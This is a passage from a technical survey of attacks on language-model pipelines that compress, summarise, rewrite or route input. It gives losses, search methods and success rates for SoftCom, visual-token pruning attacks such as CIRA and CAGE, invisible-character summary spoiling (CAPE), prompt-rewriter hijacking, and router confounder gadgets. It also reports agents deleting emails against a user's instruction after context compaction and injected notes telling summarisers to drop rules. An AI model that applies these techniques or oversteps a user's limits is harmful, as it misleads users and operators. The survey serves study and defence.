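SoftCom is the part of CompressionAttack that targets soft compressors. Write h for the compressed form of the edited text, h_base for that of the original, and h_target for that of another text the attacker has chosen. SoftCom minimises one of two losses:

L_targeted = −cos(h, h_target)

L_untargeted = cos(h, h_base).

The first loss pulls h towards the target, and the second pushes it away from the original. A supplier could make the target a set of descriptions in which its own laptop is clearly the best.

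Suppose the original text compresses to (0.6, 0.8) and the target to (0.8, −0.6). Their cosine is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. If an edit to the text moves its compressed vector to (1, 0), the cosine with the target rises from 0 to 0.8, and the cosine with the original falls from 1 to 0.6.

SoftCom can append a suffix of optimised embeddings or alter the embeddings already in the text. It alters them either by replacing each token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary or by adding a small vector, Δ, to each embedding. Penalties keep the changes small. In a question-answering test of the Δ version on AutoCompressors, 94.3% of attacks succeeded, and the cosine similarity with the original fell to −0.50. Without the penalties, the success rate rose to 98.6% and the cosine similarity fell to −0.71.

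The table gives the main results.

| Test | ICAE | AutoCompressors |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, no attack | 8% | 10% |
| Promotion, suffix | 35% | 40% |
| Promotion, edited embeddings | 46% | 38% |
| Degradation, suffix | 96% | 80% |
| Degradation, edited embeddings | 96% | 83% |
| Question answering, no attack | 16% | 37% |
| Question answering, suffix | 73% | 89% |
| Question answering, edited embeddings | 86% | 98% |

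SoftCom's average ASR is 65% for recommendations, compared with 9% without an attack, and 87% for question answering, compared with 27%. As with HardCom, the recommendation average combines a hard task, promotion, which succeeded about 40% of the time, with an easy one, degradation, which succeeded about 89% of the time. SoftCom's degradation rate against AutoCompressors was close to the 80% that random picks would give. Its promotion rate was about twice the 20% expected from random picks, so SoftCom steers the choice, though less reliably than HardCom, which reached 68%.

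Some of SoftCom's successes may be blank answers. Liu and colleagues found that Mistral-7B, the model behind ICAE, sometimes stopped before writing anything. Adding a direct question at the end of the prompt made this rarer but didn't eliminate it. Under the paper's formulas, an empty reply counts as a success for both degradation and question answering. An empty reply is enough for an attacker who wants to block an answer, but it is weaker evidence that SoftCom can change how the model interprets a text.

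### From edited embeddings to text

SoftCom needs more access than the outsider has in Liu and colleagues' scenario, who can only publish content and read the backend model's answers. To calculate how an edit changes h, the attacker must know the compressor's parameters. They might have them if the developer used a published compressor unchanged. With AutoCompressors, the compressor is the backend model, so an attacker who knows the compressor's parameters also knows the backend model's. The Δ version also penalises changes in the model's output probabilities, which an attacker can't calculate from final answers alone.

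A bigger obstacle is that SoftCom's edits may not correspond to any text. An application that receives text looks up each token's embedding in its own table, so an outsider can't supply an embedding that isn't there. Suppose two tokens have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and SoftCom produces a mixture of 60% of the first and 40% of the second. The result is (0.6, 0.4), which matches neither token. The attacker could round it to the first token, but the compressed vector might then be far from the target. If the first token was the original one, rounding just restores the original text. SoftCom's penalty makes this more likely because it favours mixtures close to the original token.

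The paper describes no method for turning edited embeddings back into text and gives no success rate for the resulting text. It does report results from text-based detectors on SoftCom's edits, which suggests that some conversion took place. SoftCom's average stealth score of 0.934 is the cosine similarity between the original and modified inputs, so it doesn't measure whether a person would notice anything odd. Anyone who could insert embeddings directly would already control the application and could rewrite the prompt instead.

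When Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked retrievers by inserting ideal embeddings directly, they did only a little better than with text from their search, at least for questions on a single subject. SoftCom needs the same comparison. Until someone makes it, the 65% and 87% apply to an attacker who can edit embeddings inside the application. A supplier who controls only a web page would probably do worse.

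### How vision-language models choose image tokens

An attacker who uploads an image has an easier task. Image files store each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers, usually from 0 to 255. The attacker can change many of them by a few units each, and the application will read the altered values unless it resizes or recompresses the image first.

A vision encoder divides the picture into small squares, called patches, and turns each into a vector. Another network converts these vectors into image tokens, which join the text tokens in the language model's input. LLaVA-v1.5, an open model common in these experiments, produces 576 image tokens per picture. In *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that image tokens make up around 80% of the input in common tasks.

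The computation required for attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the others, grows with the square of the input's length. A LLaVA prompt with 576 image tokens and 144 text tokens has 720 tokens in total. If the model keeps only 64 of the image tokens, the prompt shrinks to 208 tokens and attention takes about a twelfth as much computation, since 720² is 518,400 and 208² is 43,264.

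To decide which image tokens to keep, many methods use attention weights, which measure how much the model draws on one token when it processes another. A method guided by the question can score image token j as

s_j = (1/|R|) × Σ over i in R of a_ij,

where R is a set of text tokens and a_ij is the weight that text token i gives to image token j. The method keeps the tokens with the highest scores.

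Suppose an employee uploads a photograph of a laptop's label and asks for the battery capacity. Four patches show the logo, the printed capacity, the case and the desk, with scores of 0.30, 0.27, 0.25 and 0.18. A model that keeps the two highest-scoring patches retains the logo and the capacity. If small pixel changes swap the scores of the capacity and the case, the model keeps the case and discards the capacity, which it needs to answer the question.

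The main methods in these experiments differ in where they remove tokens.

| Method | Where it removes tokens | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| VisionZip | Before the language model | Patches with high attention in the vision encoder, plus merged versions of the rest |
| VisPruner | Before the language model | Half by importance, half for variety |
| PruMerge | Before the language model | High-attention patches merged with similar ones |
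| FastV | After the language model's second layer | Patches with the most attention from the last text token |
| PDrop | At several layers of the language model | Fewer patches at each stage, by a similar score |
| SparseVLM | At several layers of the language model | Patches relevant to selected text tokens, with some of the others merged |

FastV, PDrop and SparseVLM don't fit the form M(f(x), q) because they delete tokens inside M. FastV lets the first two layers process every image token, ranks the tokens by M's attention, and then removes the low-ranked ones. The parameters that produce this ranking may therefore have had safety training. The pruning rules have no trained parameters of their own, but they use scores from a trained network, which is M for FastV and the vision encoder for VisionZip.

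Pruning inside the language model M has much the same effect as pruning before it. Later layers can't attend to a patch that FastV has removed, and can use only the information that the first two layers passed from it to other tokens. The location of the pruning matters more for the access an attacker needs, because calculating FastV's ranking exactly requires the language model, while calculating VisionZip's requires only the vision encoder.

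### The Compression-Aware Attack

Zhang and colleagues first added random noise to images and found that it reduced accuracy more when the model kept fewer image tokens. They then made the model choose tokens from the noisy image using the clean image's ranking, and accuracy returned almost to its level on clean images. The noise had therefore reduced accuracy mostly by changing the ranking, while the tokens themselves remained usable.

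Their Compression-Aware Attack, posted in January 2026, changes the ranking deliberately. It alters only patches that the model considers unimportant, so the evidence for the right answer stays in the picture. For each pair of an unimportant token ℓ and an important token m, it adds the loss

−log σ(s_ℓ − s_m), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The loss is 1.31 when ℓ scores 1 point below m and 0.31 when ℓ scores 1 point above, so minimising the loss ranks unimportant tokens above important ones. A similar loss reverses the order among the unimportant tokens, so the least useful ones rank highest. Another term changes the content of the promoted tokens to remove any remaining clues.

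In the white-box version, the attacker knows the model's parameters, the question, the layer where compression starts and the retention rate. Zhang and colleagues measured success by the compression sensitivity gap. They calculated the share of its clean accuracy that a model keeps under attack without compression, then subtracted the share it keeps with compression. On POPE, a set of questions about whether an object appears in a picture, LLaVA kept 94.08% of its clean accuracy without compression and 41.09% with FastV compression, a gap of 52.99 percentage points.

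The average gap across three models, three datasets and three compressors was 47.61 points, compared with 2.36 for random noise. In these tests, 20% of the image tokens were kept and each colour value could change by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. For LLaVA with FastV on POPE, the gap grew from 28.55 points when the model kept half of the image tokens to 77.14 when it kept a tenth.

A full model can recover because its later layers attend to the important patches again, which a compressed model can't do because it has already discarded those patches.

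In the black-box version, the attacker prepares the image on a surrogate model. Models differ in which parts of a picture they treat as unimportant, so Zhang and colleagues add a blank border and optimise it to attract attention. The border accounts for about 30% of the patches, so if the target model keeps 20% of its image tokens, all of the kept tokens can come from the border.

This version produced an average gap of 29.97 points without access to the target model or its compression settings. But the border is visible, since its colour values can change by the full 255 steps, though Zhang and colleagues argue that it looks like a natural margin. Cropping it off would presumably stop most of the attack. Even without compression, the target models kept only 81% to 89% of their accuracy, so testing the full model would reveal some of the damage.

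### Failures that appear only under compression

The compression sensitivity gap separates the compressor's failures from the full model's only on average, so opposite errors can cancel. Suppose a model has the same clean accuracy with and without compression, and answers 80 of 100 attacked images correctly in each setting. The gap is zero even if the model answers ten of those images correctly only without compression and ten others only with it. The first ten would pass a test of the full model but fail when compression is used.

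Such failures can also be intermittent. Zhang and colleagues point out that some systems keep fewer image tokens when demand is high. The same image could cause an error at a busy time but not when an engineer investigates later.

*Still There, No Longer Seen* therefore compares the two answers image by image. For a compressor that keeps K tokens, the test starts with the set S_K of cases that the model answers correctly both with and without compression before any attack. Let c_i be 1 if the full model still answers case i correctly after the attack and 0 if not, and let c_i,K be the same for the compressed model. The compression-specific failure rate is

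CSFR_K = (1/|S_K|) × Σ over i in S_K of c_i × (1 − c_i,K).

A case counts only if the full model still answers correctly on the attacked image and the compressed model answers wrongly. If 80 cases qualify and 16 fail in this way, the rate is 20%. The equivalent test for text is to run a language model on edited text with and without its compressor. Full-token ASR instead measures the share of the full model's correct answers that become wrong after the attack.

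### CAGE and CIRA

CAGE and CIRA both prepare an image without knowing the question, which compressor will be used or exactly how many tokens the compressor will keep, but they aim to cause different failures. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models under Visual Token Compression*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, introduced CAGE. Earlier attacks spread their distortion over all the image tokens, including many that the compressor would delete. CAGE concentrates distortion on tokens likely to survive across a range of plausible settings and raises the ranking of the most distorted ones. In tests on several compressors, it lowered accuracy more than an earlier attack did.

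CIRA, the attack in *Still There, No Longer Seen*, tries to hide good evidence while leaving it intact. It ranks image tokens by attention in the vision encoder and changes the pixels to push this ranking towards its reverse. A second term limits how far the vectors of the displaced tokens move from their original directions, so that a model that keeps them can still use them. The attack maximises

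L = L_rank + 0.8 × L_preserve.

The second term gives the most weight to tokens that many compression settings would remove only after the attack. Suppose the attacker expects the compressor to keep between 32 and 192 tokens, and the attack moves a token from 10th place to 101st. The compressor would now drop that token if it keeps 100 tokens or fewer. This is true for 69 of the 161 possible settings, so the token's weight is 0.43.

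The main test used LLaVA-v1.5-7B with three datasets, four compressors and four values of K. Each colour value could change by at most 4 steps.

| Attack | Uses the question and language model? | Mean CSFR | Full-token ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| VEAttack, an earlier attack on vision encoders | No | 5.49% | 45.95% |
| CAGE | No | 5.92% | 50.20% |
| Compression-Aware Attack | Yes | 3.24% | 3.32% |
| CIRA | No | 20.35% | 6.92% |

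CIRA caused more than three times as many compression-specific failures as CAGE and far fewer errors in the full model. CAGE caused wrong answers in about half of cases even when the model kept every token, and none of those cases can count towards its CSFR. CIRA is therefore more dangerous for a developer who tests the full model and then deploys a compressed one, but CAGE may be worse for an operator who cares about the total number of errors.

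CIRA's mean CSFR rose from 12.04% when the compressor kept 192 tokens to 28.78% when it kept 32. The mean was highest for PruMerge, at 31.96%. CIRA also worked against FastV, with a mean CSFR of about 16%, even though FastV ranks tokens by attention in the language model, which the attacker never sees. The encoder's ranking must therefore overlap somewhat with the language model's.

With VisionZip, removing the ranking term cut the mean CSFR from 18.22% to 3.68%. Removing the preservation term barely changed the CSFR but raised full-token ASR from 6.92% to 23.10%. *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach and adds an explicit loss that preserves the image's meaning.

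Another experiment directly tested whether the choice of tokens causes the errors. It used images on which VEAttack had caused failures that occurred only with compression. Without changing the images further, the experiment swapped 7.5% of the individually kept tokens for discarded ones. Random swaps corrected 17.4% of the answers, while swaps guided by the right answer corrected 42.0%. The compressor had discarded usable evidence in many of these cases, though the guided swaps left more than half of the failures uncorrected.

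### Why the Compression-Aware Attack scores so differently

The Compression-Aware Attack has an average gap of 47.61 points in Zhang and colleagues' tests but a mean CSFR of only 3.24% in the later comparison. The difference between the two measures can't explain the whole discrepancy. On LLaVA with FastV and POPE, the gap was 52.99 points with 20% of the tokens kept (about 115 tokens), while the CSFR in the later comparison was 2.90% with 128 tokens.

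A likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues allowed colour changes of up to 32 steps instead of 4. They also matched the attack to the compression setting, while the later comparison reused each image across compressors and values of K. The low score therefore measures the attack under CIRA's conditions and doesn't refute the original result.

CIRA's advantage is also less clear on two newer models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. With FastV, the Compression-Aware Attack had a higher average CSFR than CIRA on all three datasets for both models. CAGE beat CIRA in several other tests. On Qwen3-VL with PruMerge, for example, CAGE reached 13.14% on MME, a set of yes-or-no questions about images, compared with 6.49% for CIRA.

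CIRA did best on TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs. Its average CSFR on Qwen3-VL with VisionZip was 49.72%. But CSFR counts only questions that the compressed model answered correctly before the attack, and compression alone had already reduced accuracy from 88.6% to an average of 40.6%. The failures therefore amount to at most about 20% of all questions. An operator who saw compression reduce accuracy that much on clean images would probably compress less.

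All these tests measure wrong answers to questions about single images. *Still There, No Longer Seen* cautions that a wrong answer under compression isn't necessarily a safety failure, and that a correct answer from the full model doesn't show that its safety training is intact.

### When pruning helps

Pruning can also remove the tokens an attack depends on. Zhang and colleagues found that compression often weakened conventional attacks prepared against uncompressed models. Under one such attack on the MME benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL answered 20.51% of questions correctly without compression and 32.69% with FastV.

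*Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs* (2026) develops this into a pruning method called OOD-VTP. On Qwen2.5-VL with images from CAGE, OOD-VTP did better than both FastV and the uncompressed model on ordinary questions and on a safety test. But CAGE doesn't try to keep the full model's answers correct, so this result doesn't show whether OOD-VTP would resist an attack such as CIRA, which hides the evidence but leaves it usable.

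## Summarisers and prompt rewriters

Many agents shorten text by asking a chat model to summarise it in ordinary sentences, and some applications ask one to reword the user's prompt. These models have usually had safety training, but for conversation rather than for faithful summarising or rewriting.

### How an agent summarises its history

An agent's software starts compaction, the step that replaces old history with a summary, when the history nears the longest input the model accepts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write the trigger as

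ℓ(H) ≥ α L_max,

where ℓ(H) is the length of the history H in tokens, L_max is the model's limit and α is a fraction that the developer sets. With a limit of 128,000 tokens and an α of 0.8, compaction starts at 102,400 tokens.

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that a summariser has to select what to keep before the next question arrives. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), summaries lose exact numbers, edge cases and exceptions first, because they favour broad patterns. A summary might therefore drop a rule that orders above $1,000 need approval, since the rule contains an exact number and is an exception.

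In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to delete any until told. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, a neutral message such as "continue" led it to delete emails in 30 of the 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so the agent sometimes disobeyed the instruction even when it was in its context.

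In larger tests, the compactors kept only 17% of such instructions on average, compared with 81% in Salle and colleagues' coding sessions. Wang and colleagues' main tests were harsher because each instruction appeared only once, at the start of about 100,000 tokens, and many of the histories were unrelated conversations joined together. On one dataset, retention was about 90% when the history was only 10,000 tokens long. But no compactor kept more than 28.6% of the constraints that occurred naturally in a set of coding tasks, so the choice of summariser probably matters too.

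Compaction can also change who appears to have written a piece of text. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and the software inserted the summary as a user message every time. Text from a web page first reaches the backend model as tool output, which has little authority, but after compaction it can return in a message that the model attributes to the user.

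### Summaries of summaries

A long session goes through compaction several times. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes each update as

S_t = C(S_{t−1}, Δ_t),

where C is the summariser, S_{t−1} is the previous summary and Δ_t is the history since then. The summariser no longer has the original text behind S_{t−1}, so it can't restore a rule that an earlier round dropped.

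If each round of compaction had an independent 81% chance of keeping a rule, the rule would have a 43% chance (0.81⁴) of surviving four rounds. Real rounds aren't independent, because a summariser may copy a rule that the last summary stated prominently. Even so, Chen found that violations rose from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four rounds.

False statements can also carry over from one summary to the next. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) proposes removing any entry in a new summary that comes from neither the agent's environment nor its earlier memory. But a false entry that passes this check once becomes part of that memory, and would then count as support for itself in the next round.

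A summary can also mislead an agent about its progress. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, agents that received a summary were more likely than agents with the full history to keep acting after the task was complete. The experiments don't fully separate the effect of missing facts from the effect of a distorted account of progress.

### A publisher that spoils the summary

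Agents also summarise web pages before reasoning about them. *Out of Sight* (Xuefei Wang, 2026) targets this step to protect publishers from unauthorised scraping. In its method, CAPE, the publisher adds invisible characters to its own pages, by default equal to 5% of the text's length. People see the same text, but the characters become tokens in a language model's input and disrupt the summary.

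CAPE first searches for effective sequences on a surrogate, either Llama3-8B or Qwen3-8B, using the surrogate's gradients. It places a fixed series of T tokens after the altered text and examines the surrogate's prediction at each position. The search maximises

(1/T) × Σ over t of [H(q_t) + 0.75 log q_t(odd) − 0.30 log q_t(ordinary)].

q_t is the probability distribution over the next token, q_t(odd) is the combined probability of odd tokens, and q_t(ordinary) is the combined probability of tokens common in fluent summaries. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 0 bits when one token is certain to come next and 3 bits when eight tokens are equally likely. A high total means that the surrogate's predictions have become more uncertain and have shifted towards garbled text.

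CAPE searches the best results for short fragments, pairs of fragments that work well together, and promising positions and lengths. It uses these to guide its search against the target summariser, whose parameters the publisher doesn't know. CAPE recombines and mutates the sequences over at most 12 rounds. In each round, a small ranking model picks eight candidates, and CAPE sends only those to the target, up to a limit of 100 queries per text. CAPE uses the target's summaries to choose which candidates to develop further and to train the ranking model again.

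Wang measures damage mainly in two ways. Textual degradation covers garbled, repetitive or broken output. Information degradation (ID) compares how well the normal summary y₀ and the spoiled summary y_p preserve the source x:

ID = ½ × [F(x, y₀) − F(x, y_p) + K(x, y₀) − K(x, y_p)].

F is the share of the source's facts that a reader could recover from the summary, and K is the same share for the items needed for later tasks. If spoiling the summary lowers F from 0.9 to 0.4 and K from 0.8 to 0.2, ID is ½ × (0.5 + 0.6) = 0.55, or 55%.

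The main experiment compared CAPE with random invisible characters and with two attacks adapted to the same goal: HardCom, which is Liu and colleagues' attack on token-deleting compressors, and TAP, which searches for jailbreaks by repeatedly rewriting a prompt.

| Information degradation | Random characters | TAP | HardCom | CAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, long documents | 1.4% | 40.2% | 41.8% | 56.4% |
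| GPT-4.1, code | 0.8% | 24.1% | 23.1% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4.1, dialogue | 1.3% | 34.0% | 33.7% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, long documents | 0.9% | 33.4% | 36.2% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, code | 0.6% | 19.0% | 25.9% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, dialogue | 0.8% | 30.2% | 33.1% | 44.1% |

Random invisible characters did almost nothing, so the damage comes from the choice of sequence. The abstract's figure of up to 75.8% improvement over the strongest alternative matches the comparison with HardCom on GPT-4.1 code, but TAP did slightly better than HardCom there. The improvement over TAP is 68%, or 16.5 percentage points.

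CAPE also changed the visible text far less than TAP and HardCom did. It scored between 1.4 and 3.4 on a 0-to-100 scale of visible difference, while they scored between 26 and 52. The scores come from text-recognition software and similarity measures, not human readers, and they don't cover people who use screen readers.

Wang also tested two complete systems. In an agent built with LangGraph, a framework for language-model applications, accuracy on later tasks fell by 59.7% relative to its normal level, so an agent that normally got 80% right would get about 32%. Successful completions by GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant, fell by only 16.4%, but 38.5% of its outputs were malformed.

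A publisher can't know which summariser a scraper will use. Sequences taken straight from the small surrogates were only about half as effective on GPT-4.1 documents, with an ID of 30.7%. Sequences prepared against one commercial model transferred much better; those made for Gemini caused 49.2% textual degradation on GPT-4.1, nearly as much as the 50.8% from those made for GPT-4.1 itself. A publisher could combine sequences for four systems, which worked on all four but made the text a fifth longer.

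CAPE also affects compressors that, unlike chat models, don't follow instructions. It caused an ID of 61.2% with LLMLingua and 65.1% with Selective Context.

In the published example of a spoiled summary, a conversation about training a dialogue system becomes an account of "a satellite irrigation scheduler". The output also contains phrases such as "Do not preserve meaning" and "Introduce contradictions". The paper doesn't explain these phrases, and it is unclear why invisible characters would produce them.

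All these results assume that the scraper passes the text on unchanged. Wang acknowledges that a determined scraper could strip the invisible characters first, and leaves testing this to future work.

### Protection and attack

Wang describes the scraper as the adversary and the publisher as the victim, but an attack could use the same mechanism. A supplier could harm buyers by treating its own product page this way, so that an employee who reads the page sees the restocking fee but the purchasing assistant's summary omits it. Someone who can add hidden characters to another company's page could damage that company's description instead.

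CAPE would suit the supplier poorly because it damages the whole summary. A garbled summary is enough to protect a publisher, but it could alert the buyer's software that something is wrong. The supplier needs a fluent summary with one fact missing, and Wang didn't test whether invisible characters can remove a chosen fact while keeping the rest fluent.

### Rewriters that pick one best prompt

A prompt rewriter rephrases the user's request before the backend model answers it. Rewriting carries a risk even without an attacker, as Hou and Yang's tests on agents' instructions showed. In *Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking*, which appeared at the multimedia conference ICME in July 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues consider rewriters that produce several versions and show the user the one they rate best. They name Bing Copilot, Claude.ai and Perplexity Pro as products with such features.

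The selection step can be written as

r* = argmax over i of s(r_i, t),

where t is the user's text, r₁ to r_n are the candidate rewrites and s is the rewriter's score. Suppose two candidates for the laptop question score 0.81 and 0.80, and only the first keeps the phrase "on one charge". An edit to t that lowers the first score by 0.02 makes the rewriter choose the second. The backend model then answers a slightly different question. The user can read the chosen rewrite, but may not notice the missing phrase.

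The proposed attack, Adaptive Greedy Local Search (AGLS), replaces verbs and plural nouns in the user's text. BERT, a small public language model, ranks possible replacements for each word. At the end of each clause, AGLS measures how similar the edited text is to the original. If the similarity is below 0.80, it moves up the ranking to safer words, and if it is above 0.80, it moves down to less likely ones. In a school mathematics problem about a hotel, for example, "rooms" becomes "accommodations" and "works" becomes "is employed", which leaves the correct answer unchanged.

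AGLS needs no access to the target's parameters, but the attacker must be able to change the user's text before the rewriter receives it, perhaps through a shared prompt template or a browser extension.

Zhang and colleagues tested nine models on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of text questions. Their attack success rate (ASR) is the share of a model's correct answers that become wrong. The table shows the five strongest or largest models.

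| Model | GSM8K (school maths) | MathQA | SQuAD | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.42% | 31.08% | 20.23% | 21.47% |
| GPT-4 | 90.91% | 28.87% | 37.44% | 23.77% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.47% | 17.12% | 42.86% | 24.61% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77.78% | 39.59% | 1.10% | 20.19% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 85.71% | 80.64% | 14.41% | 6.77% |

These figures measure how sensitive the answering models are to rewording, not the effect of an attack on a prompt rewriter. In the experiments as described, the edited questions went straight to the answering models, and no rewriter generated or chose among candidates. The weakness in the selection step therefore remains a hypothesis.

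The highest rates are also based on very few answers. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 27.5% to 2.5%. Every accuracy figure for that dataset in the main results is a multiple of 2.5%, which fits a sample of about 40 questions better than the stated 1,000. If there were 40, GPT-4 went from 11 correct answers to one. Its accuracy started low because the prompt told it to answer without showing any steps, and the scoring counted even a difference in number format as an error.

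Repeated tests gave very different results. The paper's supplement lists an attack success rate of 11.40% for Llama-3.1-70B on SQuAD, compared with 42.86% in the main results. For Qwen2.5-14B on GSM8K, a separate test with the same number of candidate words gave 28.57% instead of 77.78%.

One comparison does suggest that the choice of words matters. When the attack always took the middle-ranked replacement, its ASR against GPT-4 was 36.36%, far below 90.91%. If the sample was 40 questions, though, the difference comes from only six answers.

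### Whether safety training helped

Neither *Out of Sight* nor *Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking* compared versions of the same model with and without safety training, so neither directly tested whether that training helps. Zhang and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, may explain Gemma-2-27B's low ASR on text questions. But the same model lost more than 80% of its correct answers on both sets of mathematics problems.

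Chen's attacks on summarisers give some indirect evidence. In tests on rules specific to an organisation, an attacker added a long document to the agent's history. When the document contained no instructions, agents using Claude broke the rules in 40% of runs. Adding a note that told the summariser to omit the rules as outdated cut the rate to 0%, perhaps because the note drew Claude's attention to the rules or because Claude recognised it as an attack. With a note that presented the omission as a way to save tokens, the rate was 65%, so whatever protected Claude from the first note failed against a different wording.

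Fixed notes of this kind didn't increase rule-breaking overall. Across the seven models Chen tested, agents broke rules in 28% of runs with the note and 30% of runs after ordinary compaction with no attacker.

Recognising instructions doesn't help when the attacker's text contains none. Fei and colleagues studied Progent, a security tool that works out from the user's request which actions an agent may take. In their test, the user named an account for the rent, and an attacker's notice stated a different account as fact. After a leading model summarised the history, Progent's rules allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one rule-writing model and 59% with another. The rules never allowed it when they were based only on the user's own words. The summarisers often marked injected instructions as suspicious but rarely marked false data.

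Fei and colleagues prove a limit on what any system can do if it reads only text, with no record of who wrote which part. Let p_L be the probability that the system accepts a genuine record and p_A the probability that it accepts a forged one. Then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A),

where TV measures how different the text is, on average, when the record is genuine and when it is forged. It runs from 0 for no difference to 1 for texts that never coincide. If TV is 0.1 and the system accepts 95% of genuine payment notices, it must accept at least 85% of forged ones. Training can help a summariser notice differences that exist in the text, but it can't reveal who wrote a notice that looks exactly like a real one.

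## Routers that choose which model answers

A router picks which backend model will read the text and, unlike a summariser, usually leaves the text unchanged.

The word "router" also covers relay services that connect an application to several model providers. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* (2026) describes a study of 428 such relays, nine of which inserted malicious code into the commands that models sent back to agents. To attack a learned router, by contrast, an attacker only has to change the wording of a question.

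### Scores and thresholds

A two-model router sends a prompt x to the strong model if its score S(x) reaches the threshold τ, and to the weak model otherwise. The developer sets τ so that the desired share of prompts in a typical sample reaches the strong model. Suppose ten sample prompts score 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.21, 0.23, 0.26, 0.31, 0.44 and 0.58. A developer who wants a fifth of prompts to reach the strong model sets τ at 0.44, and one who wants half sets it at 0.23. When τ is 0.23, an attacker can get the fifth prompt to the strong model by raising its score by only 0.02, from 0.21 to 0.23.

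A threshold splits traffic as intended only when the traffic resembles the questions used to set it. Shafran and colleagues first set theirs with questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, aiming to send half of them to the strong model. The same threshold sent the strong model about 98% of the questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, so they set a separate threshold for each dataset. A change in what customers ask could therefore raise an operator's bill as much as an attack would.

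### Four ways to score a question

Shafran and colleagues tested four routers from RouteLLM, a project by Ong and colleagues that publishes its code and trained parameters. All four learned from people's votes on which of two models answered a question better. *RerouteGuard*, which tests the same routers, describes how each one estimates the probability that the strong model would give the better answer.

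| Router | What it computes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity ranking | A strength ξ for each model, giving more weight to votes on similar questions | 1/(1 + e^(ξ_w − ξ_s)) |
| Matrix factorisation | A predicted quality δ for each model, from embeddings of the model and the question | σ(δ_s − δ_w) |
| BERT classifier | Probabilities that the strong model wins, the two tie, or the weak model wins | The first of the three |
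| LLM scorer | Probabilities of ratings from 1 to 5 for the weak model's answer, from a version of Llama-3-8B | The total for ratings below 4 |

The subscripts s and w stand for the strong and weak models, and σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In *RerouteGuard*, the matrix-factorisation router's threshold for GSM8K was 0.262. If the router predicts a quality of 0.2 for the strong model and 1.4 for the weak one, the score is σ(−1.2) = 0.23, and the question goes to the weak model. A prefix that narrows the gap from 1.2 to 1.0 raises the score to 0.27, so the question goes to the strong model.

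The similarity router's scores lie very close together. Its thresholds, set at the median score for each of four sets of questions, were all between 0.220 and 0.229. On GSM8K, an attack that raised its average score by only 0.016 rerouted 89.6% of the questions that would have gone to the weak model. The attack on the matrix-factorisation router raised the average score by 0.87 and rerouted 99.2%. The change in score is therefore a poor guide to how many questions an attack will reroute.

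### What rerouting costs

The upgrade rate u is the share of questions bound for the weak model that an attack moves to the strong one. The downgrade rate d is the share that moves the other way. If a share s of questions went to the strong model before the attack, the share afterwards is

s′ = s + u(1 − s) − ds.

The application that charges 2 cents per question pays 5 cents whenever the strong model answers. The table shows its costs for 1,000 questions if the weak model costs half a cent per answer and the attack has an upgrade rate of 90% and no downgrades.

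| Share meant for the strong model | Strong-model questions, before and after | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 → 920 | $14.00 | $46.40 |
| 50% | 500 → 950 | $27.50 | $47.75 |

The first developer takes in $20 from customers, so a profit of $6 becomes a loss of $26.40. The same upgrade rate multiplies its costs by 3.3 but the second developer's by only 1.7, because the second was already paying for the strong model half the time.

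These figures apply when every question carries the attack. If only a tenth of the first developer's questions do, 1,000 questions cost $17.24, an increase of 23% that still removes more than half of the profit.

### Confounder gadgets

Shafran and colleagues attack a router by adding a confounder gadget, a short string of tokens that raises the router's score, to the start of each question. They find the gadget by hill climbing. The gadget starts as ten copies of one token. In each round, the search tries 32 random replacements for the token at a random position and keeps the highest-scoring version found so far. It stops after 100 rounds, or after 25 rounds in a row without an improvement. The search needs the router's scores but not its gradients.

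The search scores the gadget alone, with no question after it, to find one that works on many questions. Shafran and colleagues found that adding a question often lowered the score. The attack still works because the gadget's own score is high enough to keep the combined score above the routing threshold τ. For instance, a gadget that scores 0.60 alone might score 0.41 in front of a question that scores 0.18. If τ is 0.26, the router sends the question to the strong model.

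The table shows the upgrade rate for each router, averaged over ten gadgets, when the attacker could query that router's scoring function directly. MT-Bench is a set of open-ended questions.

| Router | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity ranking | 100% | 90% | 98% |
| Matrix factorisation | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| BERT classifier | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LLM scorer | 73% | 95% | 94% |

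No question moved from the strong model to the weak one, so the attacker could add the gadget to every question without first guessing which model would receive it. Some of these rates are based on few questions. The similarity router already sent 81% of the 72 MT-Bench questions to the strong model, so its 100% rate is based on only about 14.

Part of the effect comes simply from adding odd text. Ten random tokens upgraded 97% of questions for the similarity router on MT-Bench, almost as many as the optimised gadgets did. On MMLU, however, random tokens upgraded only 6% of questions for the matrix-factorisation router and 14% for the BERT classifier, so most of the effect there came from optimising the gadgets.

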